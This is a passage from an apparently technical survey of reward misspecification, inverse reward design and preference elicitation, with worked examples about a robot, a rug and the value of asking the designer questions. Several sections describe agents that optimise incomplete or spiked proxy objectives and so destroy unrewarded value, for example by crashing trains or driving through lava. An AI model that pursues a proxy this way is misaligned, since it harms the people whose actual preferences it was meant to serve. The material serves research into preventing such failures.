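If returns do not diminish, the omission is harmless in this example. With utility x + y, every state in the table is worth 0, so the designer loses nothing when the robot trades the house for speed. The feasible states worth at least u then form an unbounded strip, which isn't compact. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a sufficient condition for compactness in terms of sensitivity, their term for the utility an attribute adds per unit of the resource it uses. Sensitivity must never rise as an attribute grows, and it must tend to zero. Utility and the resource constraint must also be sums with a separate term for each attribute, and the amount of resource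 used by each extra unit of an attribute must stay above some positive minimum.

A lower limit on the omitted attribute caps the loss. If the condition of the house can't fall below −1, the robot stops at x = 1 and y = −1, with a utility of about −3.1.

Lowering the omitted attribute must also free resources for the rewarded ones, however low it already is. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that the recommender example meets the conditions of their theorem, but it doesn't meet this one. Its constraint is that the squares of the four attributes add up to no more than 100, so pushing diversity below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them. If the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement, the system ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two attributes. Total utility is then 14.1, against a best possible 20, so the loss is limited.

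The theorem also assumes that the agent never stops. A designer who switched the robot off in the second row of the table would get her best possible outcome.

Finally, the agent has to take its objective literally. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave uncertainty about preferences to future work, but even a small amount changes the result in this example. Suppose the robot gives a probability of 0.01 to the designer caring about both the house and speed, and 0.99 to her caring only about speed, in which case her utility is −e^(−x). Along the resource constraint, the robot's expected utility is −e^(−x) − 0.01·e^x. This peaks at −0.2 when x ≈ 2.3, so the robot stops there. With full information it could expect −0.02, so full information is worth only 0.18, whereas the expected loss from treating the objective as complete has no limit. In the rug example, full information was worth 2.4 and the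 loss was 4.0.

The uncertain robot can still fall well short of the best outcome. If the designer does care about the house, stopping at x ≈ 2.3 gives her about −10, when −2 was possible. The robot stops at all only because its prior includes the condition of the house as something she might care about.

### The two remedies

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two changes to the set-up let the designer benefit from the robot. One is to make the robot leave every unrewarded attribute unchanged. If the proxy equals true utility with those attributes held at their starting levels, any gain in the proxy is a gain for the designer. A robot built this way would go around the rug whether or not she cared about it. It would score 6, which recovers the 4.0 points but not the 2.4. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to make a robot avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

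The other remedy lets the designer change the proxy or switch the robot off at regular intervals. This alone does not guarantee a gain, because between two checks the robot might destroy a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in a rewarded one. She can guarantee only that her utility stays the same, by switching the robot off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add the assumption that the robot is efficient, so that it gives up an omitted attribute only to get as much as possible of the rewarded ones. The designer should then reward the J attributes with the highest sensitivity, meaning those she currently cares about most. Close to the current state, anything that raises this proxy also raises true utility. If she updates the proxy often enough relative to how fast the robot works, she keeps gaining until the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive.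 In the two-attribute example, she would reward speed until x = y = 0 and then switch the robot off.

Either remedy alone improves on the starting point but may not reach the best outcome. Combining them reaches it. At each step, the designer rewards the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds everything else fixed.

Under the second remedy, the designer does give the robot information, but she decides when. The robot never works out what her next update might be worth, so it has no reason to wait for it before doing something it can't undo.

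### When the objective omits nothing

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that an objective can lead to disaster even if it lists everything its designers care about. The paper builds on a critique by Neth, who argued that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only proxies that ignore some attributes, and that proxies that respond to every attribute in a simplified way also deserve study.

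In Cross and colleagues' version, the agent wants more of everything the designer wants more of, but it may trade the attributes off at different rates. In their example, a restaurant agent cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and has accurate data on both. It could still rank highest a feasible outcome with the most meals and no satisfaction at all. Call an outcome efficient if no attribute can rise without another falling. Cross and colleagues prove that when the feasible outcomes are bounded, a proxy of this kind can push the designer's value down to a given level if and only if some efficient outcome is that bad for her. So including every attribute does guarantee an efficient outcome. Such a proxy can lead to the worst feasible outcome only if the set of feasible outcomes has an odd shape, a case they call "not terribly natural".

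Cross and colleagues also study proxies that agree with the designer almost everywhere. In one example, an agent controls two railway switches. The designer values the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last setting makes two trains crash. A proxy that copies the first three values but gives the crash a 1 is wrong about only one state, yet an agent that optimises it will crash the trains. The number of settings grows exponentially with the number of switches, so one wrong value becomes a tiny fraction of them and is easy to miss. They prove that when the possible states form a continuum, no positive tolerance for error is strict enough to rule out this failure, because a proxy can stay within the tolerance and still have a thin spike of reward at the worst state.

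These results show only what could exist. Cross and colleagues say that their spiked proxy isn't particularly natural and that, under a strict test, they would expect most natural proxies to serve people well. Estimating the probability of a catastrophe would require a prior over the proxies that training might produce, which they leave for later work.

The value of information also depends on the agent's prior. If the railway agent gave a probability of more than 0.1 to the crash being worth 0 instead of 1, it would expect less than 0.9 from crashing the trains and would leave both switches straight. The literal agent crashes them because it is certain that the crash is worth 1.

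### Measuring how wrong an objective is

Other research measures how far a stated or learned reward function is from the true one. Observing how an agent behaves under the learned function is not enough to measure this difference. Suppose a user prefers A to B to C, but the agent has learned to prefer A to C to B. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that the agent will correctly choose A as long as A is available. If A becomes unavailable after deployment, the agent will choose C, the user's least favourite.

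Gleave and colleagues therefore compare the reward functions directly, with a distance called EPIC. EPIC first removes differences that cannot affect which policy is best. For example, two reward functions may differ only by a term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any bounded function of the state. Over a full run these terms cancel, except for a part that depends only on the starting state. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted reward functions over a chosen set of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 for equivalent functions to 1 for opposite ones.

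Their main theorem turns this distance into a bound on regret. If an agent optimises the wrong reward function, its regret under the true one is at most

16 · K · ‖R‖ · distance / (1 − γ)

Here ‖R‖ measures the size of the true rewards, and K is smaller when the chosen transitions resemble those the optimal policies go through. The bound holds even in untested environments, but it can be very loose when the agent acts over a long horizon, because 1 − γ is then close to zero.

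An example in Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) shows how a stated reward close to the true one can still lead to the worst possible result. An agent can be in an ordinary state with reward 0, at a stepping stone with reward −1, or at a goal with a large reward M. It can reach the goal only through the stepping stone, and after each visit to the goal it must spend a long time in the ordinary state. The stated reward is correct except that it gives the stepping stone M/20, perhaps because the designer values it as a step towards the goal. If M is large and the wait is long enough, the agent does best under the stated reward by staying on the stepping stone forever, which gives it a true average reward of −1, the lowest possible. If M = 100 and EPIC weights all states equally, the distance between the two reward functions is only about 0.03.

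*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) proposes a family of reward-function distances that take account of how the environment works. It measures regret as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies, and proves that these distances give both an upper and a lower bound on worst-case regret. A small distance is therefore necessary as well as sufficient for low worst-case regret. No distance that ignores the environment could give such a lower bound because, as Gleave and colleagues note, if the next state is random whatever the agent does, every policy is equally good and even the worst reward function does no harm. Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, one of the STARC distances had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

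These results describe what happens when an agent optimises one reward function and another is true. They don't measure what the agent would gain by asking, which can move in the opposite direction from its regret. For example, adding the option of rolling up the rug and putting it back, which is worth 9 under either objective, raises the literal robot's regret when the rug matters from 16 to 19, because the robot passes up a better option. But it lowers the value of full information from 2.4 to 0.6. The literal robot's expected shortfall is then 7.6 points, of which 7.0 come from treating the objective as complete.

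Distances also leave out two things that affect the value of information: the prior and the scale of the rewards. The stated objective is equally far from "the rug matters" whether that has a probability of 0.4 or 0.01, but full information is worth 2.4 points in the first case and 0.16 in the second. A reward function and ten times that function are at distance zero, which makes sense for comparing how they rank policies. But multiplying the "rug does not matter" column by ten raised the value of full information from 2.4 to 6.4.

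A small regret bound can show that a question is not worth asking, since full information is never worth more than the largest regret the agent could incur under any candidate objective. A large bound does not show that the question is worth asking, because it may mean only that the agent should stop following its stated objective literally.

### Treating the stated reward as evidence

Van Roy begins his notes with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. Van Roy suggests that the story could have ended well if the genie had been aware of its uncertainty and had checked whether Midas meant food as well. But a genie that takes the wish literally has no such uncertainty. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way to give an agent this uncertainty. The agent treats the stated reward as an observation about what the designer wants,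 and interprets it in light of the environment she had in mind when she wrote it.

They assume that a designer is more likely to choose a stated reward if it leads to good behaviour in that environment:

P(stated reward | true objective) ∝ exp( β · expected true value of the behaviour it produces there )

The parameter β represents how good the designer is at choosing rewards. The agent then applies Bayes' rule to get a probability for each possible true objective.

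Suppose the designer wrote her instruction with a bare room in mind. In that room, a reward for speed alone would produce the same crossing as a reward for both speed and care of the rug, so the robot learns nothing about the rug from her choice between them. The probabilities stay at 0.6 and 0.4, and the robot takes the long path. This recovers the 4.0 points, and the robot can calculate that an answer is worth another 2.4.

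The designer's silence about the rug means more if the room she had in mind had a rug across the short path. With β = 0.1 and a robot that follows its stated reward exactly, she would omit the rug from the reward with a probability of about 0.60 if she did not care about it and 0.17 if she did. The robot's probability that the rug does not matter therefore rises from 0.6 to 0.84. It now takes the short path, though an answer would still be worth up to 2.5 points. With β = 0.5, it would be almost certain that the rug does not matter, and asking would be worth practically nothing. So an agent that overestimates how carefully the designer chose her words behaves almost like a literal one.

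Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in a grid world called Lavaland. A designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and prefers dirt to grass. Her training map contains only dirt, grass and the target, but 5 per cent of the test map is lava, which she forgot to mention. In one version, the robot has a separate feature for lava. In another, two sensors give matching readings for all the terrain in training, but one reads lava as the target and the other reads it as grass. In the hardest versions, lava has no feature of its own and the robot has to work from 50-dimensional observations. A robot that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally, and it avoided lava reliably in the simple versions. Both robots did worse when the reward depended on the output of a classifier trained only on dirt, grass and the target.

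This result depends on the robot planning for the worst case as well as on its uncertainty. The robot scored each step with the least favourable of a sample of plausible reward functions, whereas a robot that maximised expected reward would consider only their average. If the plausible rewards for lava are spread evenly around zero, their average is zero, and such a robot drives through lava just like a literal robot whose reward ignores it. In that case, treating the objective as complete loses no expected reward, and the whole shortfall is the value of the missing information. Planning for the worst case keeps the robot out of the lava but does not supply that information. It would also make the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. They expected follow-up questions to the designer to be key, and left them to future work.

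The method also requires the true objective, or something close to it, to be among the candidates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that represents terrain only by its colour values and assumes that reward is a weighted sum of them. Probably no such sum describes what the designer wants, so inference won't find it. Similarly, a robot that can't tell a rug from bare floor can't be uncertain about the rug. Inverse reward design turns a wrong objective into an incomplete one only for things the agent can represent.

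### Adding questions

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) lets the agent ask the designer questions about what she wants. In one example, Alice is training a software agent to buy flights, and she adjusts its reward function until it picks the right one, a $7 nonstop flight. She forgets to penalise overnight flights because the agent never wrongly chose one during training. Her reward function shows which training flight she likes best, but not how she would rank the others. So the agent asks her to choose between two reward functions, one that favours a $6 overnight flight and one that favours an $8 daytime flight. When she picks the second, the agent learns that she would pay extra to avoid flying overnight.

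The agent asks the questions it expects to most reduce its uncertainty about the user's objective, which are not necessarily the ones that would most improve its decisions. When simulated users chose from small sets of reward functions, the agent had lower regret in new environments than with ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five questions, even when the sets were random. Selecting the questions actively improved the results further.

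Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, object that there may be no single true reward function for an agent to infer. On their account, a designer expects the agent to reach some states and avoid others, and she picks a reward that would meet these expectations if the world worked as she believes. The reward is misspecified if some policy that is optimal for it in the real world violates an expectation. In their example, one of two switches leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, but the designer believes the reverse. Any reward that looks right to her therefore makes the agent press the switch that leads to the unsafe state.

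This example depends on a restriction on where the designer can place rewards. Mechergui and Sreedharan attach rewards to actions taken in states, and the agent can't act once it reaches an end state, so a reward can only favour one switch over the other. If the designer could reward the safe state itself, the same reward function would be right in both the world she imagines and the real one. Her mistake is about the switches, not about what she wants. Still, the example shows that an agent can go wrong if it interprets a stated reward without considering what the designer believed about the world.

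Their algorithm assumes that the agent knows those beliefs. It works out which states every optimal policy would visit in the world as she imagines it, and which states none would visit. She may want the agent to reach the first group and avoid the second. The algorithm then looks for a policy that meets all of these possible expectations in the real world, and asks her about particular states only if it can't find one. In grid worlds of up to 12 by 12 cells, Mechergui and Sreedharan report that it asked about 1 to 14 questions on average, depending on the task. A version of inverse reward design violated about 1 to 6 expectations on average. However, that version replaced the Bayesian inference with a simple rule and could not ask questions, so the comparison is weak evidence about the original method.

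An agent that follows this algorithm stops asking once it has a policy that meets every expectation, without considering whether another answer would let it do better. A robot that had found an acceptable way around the rug would not ask about the short path, even if the answer was worth 2.4 points and asking took almost no effort.

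## What one answer from the designer is worth

An agent that can ask questions has to decide whether the next one is worth asking. The value of full information, 2.4 points for the robot and the rug, is the expected gain when the designer's answer reveals the whole objective and is certain to be true. A real answer may reveal only part of the objective, and it may be wrong because the designer misread the question or answered carelessly. The value of an answer is the expected gain from hearing one answer like this before choosing.

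### Calculating the value

The robot needs a response model, which gives the probability of each reply under each possible true objective. Suppose it asks the designer whether she cares about the rug, and assumes that her reply is correct with probability 0.8 whichever objective is true. It can then consider each possible reply before she gives one.

The probability that she will reply that she doesn't mind is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. By Bayes' rule, the robot's probability that the rug does not matter would then rise from 0.6 to 0.48 / 0.56, or about 0.86. The short path would be worth about 7.14, so the robot would switch to it. If she replies that she does mind, which has probability 0.44, the robot's probability that the rug does not matter would fall to about 0.27, and it would stay with the long path, worth 6. The average over the two replies is 0.56 × 7.14 + 0.44 × 6 = 6.64. Acting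 now is worth 6, so the answer is worth 0.64.

Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, define the same quantity for recommender systems, where the choice is which item to recommend. For a question q with possible replies r, it is

Σ P(r | q) · max over π of E[ V(π, R) | r ] − max over π of E[ V(π, R) ]

If the designer's answer in the rug example is right with probability a, it is worth 8.8a − 6.4 points when a is above about 0.727, and nothing when a is between 0.5 and that threshold. The robot takes the short path only if its probability that the rug does not matter is above 0.8, and a less reliable "I don't mind" can't raise that probability enough.

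| Probability that the reply is right | Probability that the rug does not matter, after "I don't mind" | Value of the answer | Information gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.7 | 0.78 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 1.52 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.4 | 0.97 |

The value of an answer also depends on when the designer makes mistakes. Vendrov and colleagues consider a logistic response model, in which people choose the better of two options more reliably when the options differ more in value. Suppose the robot asks which path she would prefer. The paths differ by 4 points if the rug doesn't matter and by 16 if it does. With a noise level of 4 points, she answers correctly 73 per cent of the time in the first case and 98 per cent in the second, or about 83 per cent overall. The answer is worth 1.64 points. If she were right 83 per cent of the time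 in both cases, it would be worth only 0.92. Her errors in the logistic model do less harm because they rarely send the robot over a rug she cares about.

All of these figures depend on the response model being correct, and an agent with a mistaken model can end up worse off than if it had not asked.

### Why information gain is a different measure

The last column of the table shows the information gain, which is the expected fall in the robot's uncertainty about the objective, in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. An answer that is right 70 per cent of the time has some information gain but no value, because it cannot change the robot's path.

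Ranking questions by information gain can therefore lead the robot to ask the wrong one. Suppose the robot also doesn't know whether the designer prefers tea or coffee, and considers them equally likely. A truthful answer about drinks yields 1 bit, and one about the rug yields 0.97 bits. If the robot chose the more informative question, it would ask about drinks, even though that answer is worth nothing to it and an answer about the rug is worth 2.4 points.

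Removing irrelevant preferences from the list doesn't fully solve this. Suppose the robot knows that driving over the rug does some harm, but not how much. The harm is between 0 and 20 points, with all values equally likely. The short path is worth 10 minus the harm, which averages 0, so the robot plans to take the long path, worth 6. Asking whether the harm is more than 10 points yields a full bit but is worth nothing, because even if the harm is below 10, it averages 5, and the short path is then worth only 5, still less than the long path. Asking whether the harm is more than 4 points yields only 0.72 bits but is worth 0.4 points, as much as knowing the harm exactly.

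The better question is whether the harm is above or below the break-even point. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) prove a general version of this in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*. If a person's utilities for different outcomes are independent, the best threshold for a yes-or-no question about one of those utilities is always a value at which two strategies tie.

Vendrov and colleagues note that information gain is often easier to compute, but that often only a small part of the information bears on the decision. In inverse reinforcement learning, an agent watches a person act and infers the reward function she is pursuing. In the active version, the agent chooses the situations in which she demonstrates. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate two goals that such an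 agent might have. If the aim is to learn the reward itself, for example to understand what motivates a mouse in a maze, the agent should reduce its uncertainty about the reward. If the aim is to act well on the person's behalf, it needs to know only enough about the reward to find a good policy.

Bajgar and colleagues give an example with two states and two actions in each. In the first state, the agent knows that one action is worth either 5 or 7 and the other is worth 1, so it knows which is better. In the second, each action is independently worth 3 with probability 0.9 and 2 with probability 0.1, so the agent doesn't know which is better. Under an early method by Lopes and colleagues, the agent requests a demonstration in the state where it is most uncertain about the demonstrator's action probabilities. With the demonstrator's rationality set to β = 2, the first state scores 1.0 and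 the second 0.86, so the agent requests a demonstration in the first state, where it already knows what to do. If the task ends after one action, full information about the rewards is worth 0 in the first state and 0.09 in the second. The demonstration would also reveal very little about the reward, since such a demonstrator picks the better action more than 99.9 per cent of the time whether it is worth 5 or 7.

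Bajgar and colleagues' own method still measures information in bits, but the information is about regret. For every state and every alternative action, a label records whether the alternative is no better than the agent's current choice, slightly better, or better by more than a set threshold. The agent requests the demonstration it expects to tell it most about these labels. They prove that this eventually gives a policy that, with probability at least 1 − δ, comes within ε of the best attainable value. Their bound on the expected number of demonstrations is very loose. With 100 states, four actions, β = 4, a discount factor of 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, it is more than a trillion.

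In practice the method needed far fewer queries. Bajgar and colleagues tested a version that gives more weight to squares the policy visits often, on a 10-by-10 grid with random rewards and only two starting squares. This version reached zero regret by the 50th query, ahead of a method that maximised information about the reward. The unweighted version did no better than that method. On an 8-by-8 grid where the agent could start anywhere, choosing queries to learn about the reward and choosing them to learn about regret gave similar results on both goals. This makes sense, because an agent that may start anywhere can use information about the reward of almost every square, while one with only two starting squares can ignore much of the grid.

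### Questions that pay only together

The value of an answer is calculated as if the agent will hear one reply and then act, which can make useful questions look worthless. Suppose the short path runs over the rug and some creaky floorboards. The designer minds each with probability 0.5, independently of the other. The short path is worth 10 if she minds neither and −10 otherwise, and the long path is still worth 6.

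Without information, the short path is worth 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 10 = −5. If the robot learns only that she doesn't mind about the rug, the short path is worth 0, which is less than 6, so that answer is worth nothing. An answer about the floorboards alone is also worth nothing. But if the robot learns both answers, it takes the short path a quarter of the time and its expected value is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 6 = 7, so the two answers together are worth 1.

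The robot doesn't always need to ask both questions. If the designer minds about the rug, the robot can take the long path without asking about the noise. It asks 1.5 questions on average, so the plan is worthwhile if the penalty for each question is less than two-thirds of a point. If the robot had to send both questions at once, the penalty for each would have to be less than half a point.

Unreliable answers can also be worth more together than separately. One answer about the rug that is right 70 per cent of the time is worth nothing. Two such answers with independent errors are worth 0.6 points, because two replies of "I don't mind" raise the robot's probability that the designer doesn't mind to 0.89. If each answer is right 90 per cent of the time, the first is worth 1.52 points and the second adds only 0.36. The errors have to be independent, so asking the designer the same question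 twice may not help. Someone else who knows her well might be a better second source.

To handle such cases, Craig Boutilier treats questioning as a sequential decision problem in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (2002). A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which the agent can't see the true state and has to act on its beliefs about it. Here the hidden state is the user's utility function, which never changes. The agent can ask a question, which has a cost and changes its beliefs, or make a decision, which ends the process. If its current beliefs are P, the best it can expect is

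V(P) = the larger of
- max over decisions d of EU(d, P)
- max over questions q of −cost(q) + γ · Σ P(r | q) · V(P after r)

Here γ is the discount factor. V appears on both sides, so each question gets credit for the further questions it makes worth asking.

Boutilier's example has six outcomes arranged in a ring. The user values two neighbouring outcomes at 0.9 to 1 and the other four at 0 to 0.1, but the system doesn't know which two. Each of six risky decisions gives an even chance of two neighbouring outcomes. A safe decision guarantees a seventh outcome, which she values at 0.7 to 0.8. If the system knew the pair, its best decision would have an expected value of 0.95, compared with 0.75 for the safe one. But a single yes-or-no question leaves at least two pairs possible. Even if the system learns that she likes a particular outcome, the best risky decision has an expected value of only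 0.725, so it still makes the safe choice. A system that looks only one question ahead therefore asks nothing. If she answers truthfully, the system can find the pair in 2.67 questions on average. Subtracting Boutilier's 0.02 per question leaves a net gain of about 0.15 before discounting.

Solving the full problem is hard because the possible utility functions form a continuum. Boutilier approximated the value of each question in advance, which took over three hours on a 2002 computer for a problem with only four outcomes. The system could then choose questions within a fraction of a second, but he reports that it often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical ones.

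He blames this on a loose approximation, but there may be another cause. When the system's beliefs are a weighted mixture of simpler beliefs, one of the paper's propositions sets the value of a question to the weighted average of its values under those simpler beliefs. This is too high, because it lets the system plan separately for each simpler belief, as if it already knew which one was right. In the rug example, the simpler beliefs are certainty that the rug does not matter, where the robot can get 10 points, and certainty that it does, where it can get 6. Before subtracting the points lost by asking, the proposition would value any question at 8.4, even the question about tea, which really leaves the robot with 6. A robot that used the proposition would ask about the tea whenever asking lost it fewer than 2.4 points.

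### Looking one question ahead

Most practical systems look only one question ahead. Chajewska and colleagues describe one that advises pregnant women about prenatal tests. The tests can detect Down's syndrome but carry some risk of miscarriage, so the best choice depends on how a woman feels about each outcome. The model has 108 outcomes, too many to ask about one by one.

The system starts with a distribution over utility functions, estimated from other women. It finds the strategy that is best on average and asks the question with the highest one-step value. Each question offers a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. After each answer, the system updates the distribution and repeats. It stops when the expected loss from its current recommendation falls below a threshold. This expected loss is the remaining value of full information.

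Chajewska and colleagues tested the system on the utility functions of 51 women from an earlier study. With the looser of two thresholds, it asked an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the mother's age, and the average loss was 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the stricter threshold, it asked an average of 5.9 to 9.0 questions, and the average loss was 0.001 to 0.015. It never needed more than 16 questions. The system treated every reply as exact, so these results don't account for human error. Chajewska and colleagues point out that people answer least reliably when they value the two options almost equally, and that most of the system's questions were well away from that point.

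This stopping rule partly avoids the weakness of looking only one question ahead. In the example of the rug and the floorboards, full information is still worth 1 point, so a robot with a threshold below 1 would keep asking even though each question is worth zero on its own. But it would have no basis for deciding which question to ask next. The rule also ignores how reliable the answers are and how hard they are to get. If the only available answers are unreliable or hard to get, the agent may keep asking after it should have acted.

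One-step methods scale to larger problems if the objective has a suitable structure. Braziunas and Boutilier (2005), in *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models*, consider objectives that are sums of terms, each of which depends on a small group of features. The groups can overlap. If the features that link a group to others stay at default values, the user can compare options within that group without thinking about the remaining features. The system can therefore ask about a few features at a time. It was fast enough for live use in a problem with 26 variables. These local questions don't show how much one group matters compared with another, so the system still has to ask some questions about complete outcomes to put the groups on a common scale.

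### Asking the designer to choose between plans

The robot could also show the designer several plans and ask which she prefers. Viappiani and Boutilier proved in 2010 that good questions of this kind are closely related to good shortlists of recommendations. Vendrov and colleagues restate the result and build on it.

Suppose the robot shows the designer a set of plans and she always picks her true favourite. For each possible pick, the robot works out the plan it would then carry out, and these plans form a second set. By the theorem, asking about the second set is worth at least as much as asking about the first. Her favourite in the second set must be at least as good for her as the plan the robot would have chosen after her reply to the original question, which is also in that set, and the robot can carry out that favourite. The best set to ask about is therefore the one in which her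 favourite has the highest expected value to her, which is also the criterion for a good shortlist.

For example, suppose the robot again has the option of cleaning the rug as it crosses (12 if the rug matters, 0 if not), and asks her to choose between cleaning and the long path. If she picks the long path, the robot learns that the rug doesn't matter to her, so it should take the short path instead. If she picks cleaning, it should clean. The second set therefore consists of the short path and cleaning, and the expected value of her favourite rises from 8.4 to 10.8.

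Viappiani and Boutilier's algorithm repeats this replacement until the set stops changing. This avoids comparing every possible set, which is impractical for large catalogues because a million items form about 500 billion pairs. When people make logistic errors, the guarantee is weaker. The replacement set may then be worth less than the original, but the maximum loss can be calculated. Vendrov and colleagues let the items' attributes vary continuously, improve a set of imaginary items by gradient ascent, and then replace each imaginary item with the nearest real one.

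The same argument covers other kinds of question. A question with k possible replies can lead the robot to at most k different plans, so asking the designer to choose among those plans is at least as good as asking the original question. Cohn, Singh and Durfee (2014) made this point about single questions and showed that it fails for sequences. Suppose there are four routes, one worth 10 to the designer and the rest worth 0, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The robot may ask two questions with two replies each. If it first asks which pair contains the good route and then which route in that pair is good, it always gets 10. If it can only ask her to compare single routes, and she answers at random when both are bad, it can expect at most 7.5. The paper therefore uses questions about sets of plans when the agent can ask several in a row.

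These results assume that the designer can tell what each plan would lead to. Mechergui and Sreedharan's designer, who was wrong about which switch was safe, would choose the wrong plan. She could still answer correctly if the agent asked which state she wanted to reach.

### What a question costs and when to ask it

A question is worth asking only if the answer is worth more than the burden of asking. Boutilier includes the user's time and mental effort in that burden, along with any computation. The burden must be measured in the same units as the rewards. If the unit is time, a reply about the rug that is right with probability 0.8 is worth about 16 per cent of the time that the short path saves.

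Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, let a robot decide during a task whether to ask. The robot has trained on many versions of the task, each with a different reward function, and can estimate how good any action would be under each. At every step, it calculates the value of asking which of two actions the person prefers, and it asks if the best such question exceeds a threshold. Myers and colleagues choose the threshold by trial, according to how many questions they want the robot to ask. (Their printed formula takes the maximum over actions before averaging over reward functions. Taken literally, this would make every question worth exactly zero, so the average has to come first.)

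Myers and colleagues acknowledge two approximations. The robot assumes that it will ask no more questions during the task, so it undervalues sequences of questions. It also scores each action as if it would follow the best policy for the true reward from the next step onwards, so it overestimates the value of acting without an answer. They argue that these errors may partly cancel, because the robot can ask later, when the policies diverge.

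In the rug example, suppose both paths begin with the same corridor. While the robot is in the corridor, the best next move is the same under either objective, so it calculates that asking is worth nothing. At the fork, a truthful answer is worth 2.4 points, so the robot asks. Waiting until then loses nothing if the designer is still there, but if she has left the room, the robot can no longer ask her.

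In a driving simulator, where people might prefer different lanes, speeds and following distances, this method scored higher and asked fewer questions than one that asked at random times and one that asked when the robot was most uncertain about the value of its best action.

Waiting for a reply also reduces what the answer is worth. In Boutilier's model every decision is final, so the agent must ask all its questions before deciding, and discounting lowers the value of deciding later. If a truthful reply about the rug arrives one step later, waiting is worthwhile only if γ × 8.4 is more than 6, or γ is above about 0.71. The designer may also never reply. If waiting subtracts 1 point and the designer replies with probability r, the expected gain from waiting is 2.4r − 1, so the robot should wait only if r is above about 0.42.

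These figures apply when the robot must either act or wait, but often only part of an action is irreversible. Suppose the robot can drive to the edge of the rug while it waits for her answer. If she doesn't mind, it has lost no time. If she minds, it has to turn back and loses 2 points in total. Its expected score is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6, compared with 7.4 if it waits at the start and loses 1 point for the delay. The robot therefore does best to carry out the reversible part of the plan and wait for her answer only before driving onto the rug.

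### An experiment with underspecified features

*Asking Smarter Questions* tests whether a robot asks better questions if it knows which parts of its objective a person failed to teach. In the simulations, a robot arm carries either a utensil near a stove or a cup of coffee near a laptop. Four features of each scene matter to the person, such as the distance to the stove or how upright the cup is. The robot's list of features also includes some that don't matter, such as the distance to a banana.

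A simulated teacher gives ten demonstrations but ignores one or two of the relevant features. Standard active learning takes its prior from these demonstrations, including any misleading evidence about the neglected features. The robot can then be confident and wrong, like the robot that gave a probability of 0.95 to the rug not mattering and undervalued asking. The new method uses the demonstrations to identify the neglected features and a language model to identify the irrelevant ones. It keeps what the demonstrations show about the well-taught features, treats the neglected ones as unknown, and sets the weights of the irrelevant ones close to zero.

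The robot then shows the teacher pairs of movements and asks which is better. It picks the pair with the highest information gain, so in principle it could waste questions like the robot that asked about tea. The new prior makes this less likely, because most of the remaining uncertainty is about features that matter.

The success measure was the average true reward of the 20 test movements that the robot ranked highest, scaled by the range of rewards in the test set. Across 20 combinations of scene and neglected features, with five runs of each, the new prior beat the standard method by 13.0 per cent after five questions and 11.3 per cent after ten. The largest gain was 30.8 per cent, after four questions in the stove scene, when the teacher had neglected both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at them. When the robot wrongly classed a well-taught feature as neglected,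 it discarded useful information and started at a disadvantage.

The robot could also tell the teacher which features it was unsure about and ask them to focus on those. In the simulations with one neglected feature, this helped at first, but performance later declined. Answers that consider only one feature, such as the distance to the laptop, don't show the robot how to trade it off against others, such as keeping the cup upright.

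Twelve people then answered ten questions for each of two coffee tasks, using the old and the new prior, each with and without explanations. The new prior and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and they helped more together. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the reported workload, though people did not significantly prefer them overall. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others.

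The experimenters told the robot which feature was neglected, so the study did not test whether the robot could identify that feature from real people's demonstrations. The robot also asked a fixed number of questions, without checking whether the next answer was worth the person's time. The study gives some idea of the effort answering took. On a standard workload questionnaire, people rated the physical demand of answering at 3.8, compared with 31.7 for a separate group who guided a robot arm by hand. The difference in overall workload, 17.4 against 24.2, was not statistically significant.

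## Valuing information without probabilities over objectives

So far, every estimate of an answer's value has relied on a prior, such as the 0.6 probability that the rug does not matter. If the robot has never met the designer and knows little about people like her, it may be impossible to justify that number. It may be easier to agree on a list of objectives she could have, without deciding how likely each one is. The robot can still use this list to choose a path and calculate how much her answer could be worth.

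### Minimax regret

A policy's maximum regret is its largest regret under any objective on the list. Minimax regret is the lowest maximum regret any policy can achieve. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* recommends choosing by this criterion when there is no distribution over the user's possible utility functions.

| | Regret if the rug does not matter | Regret if the rug matters | Maximum regret |
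|---|---|---|---|
| Short path | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Long path | 4 | 0 | 4 |
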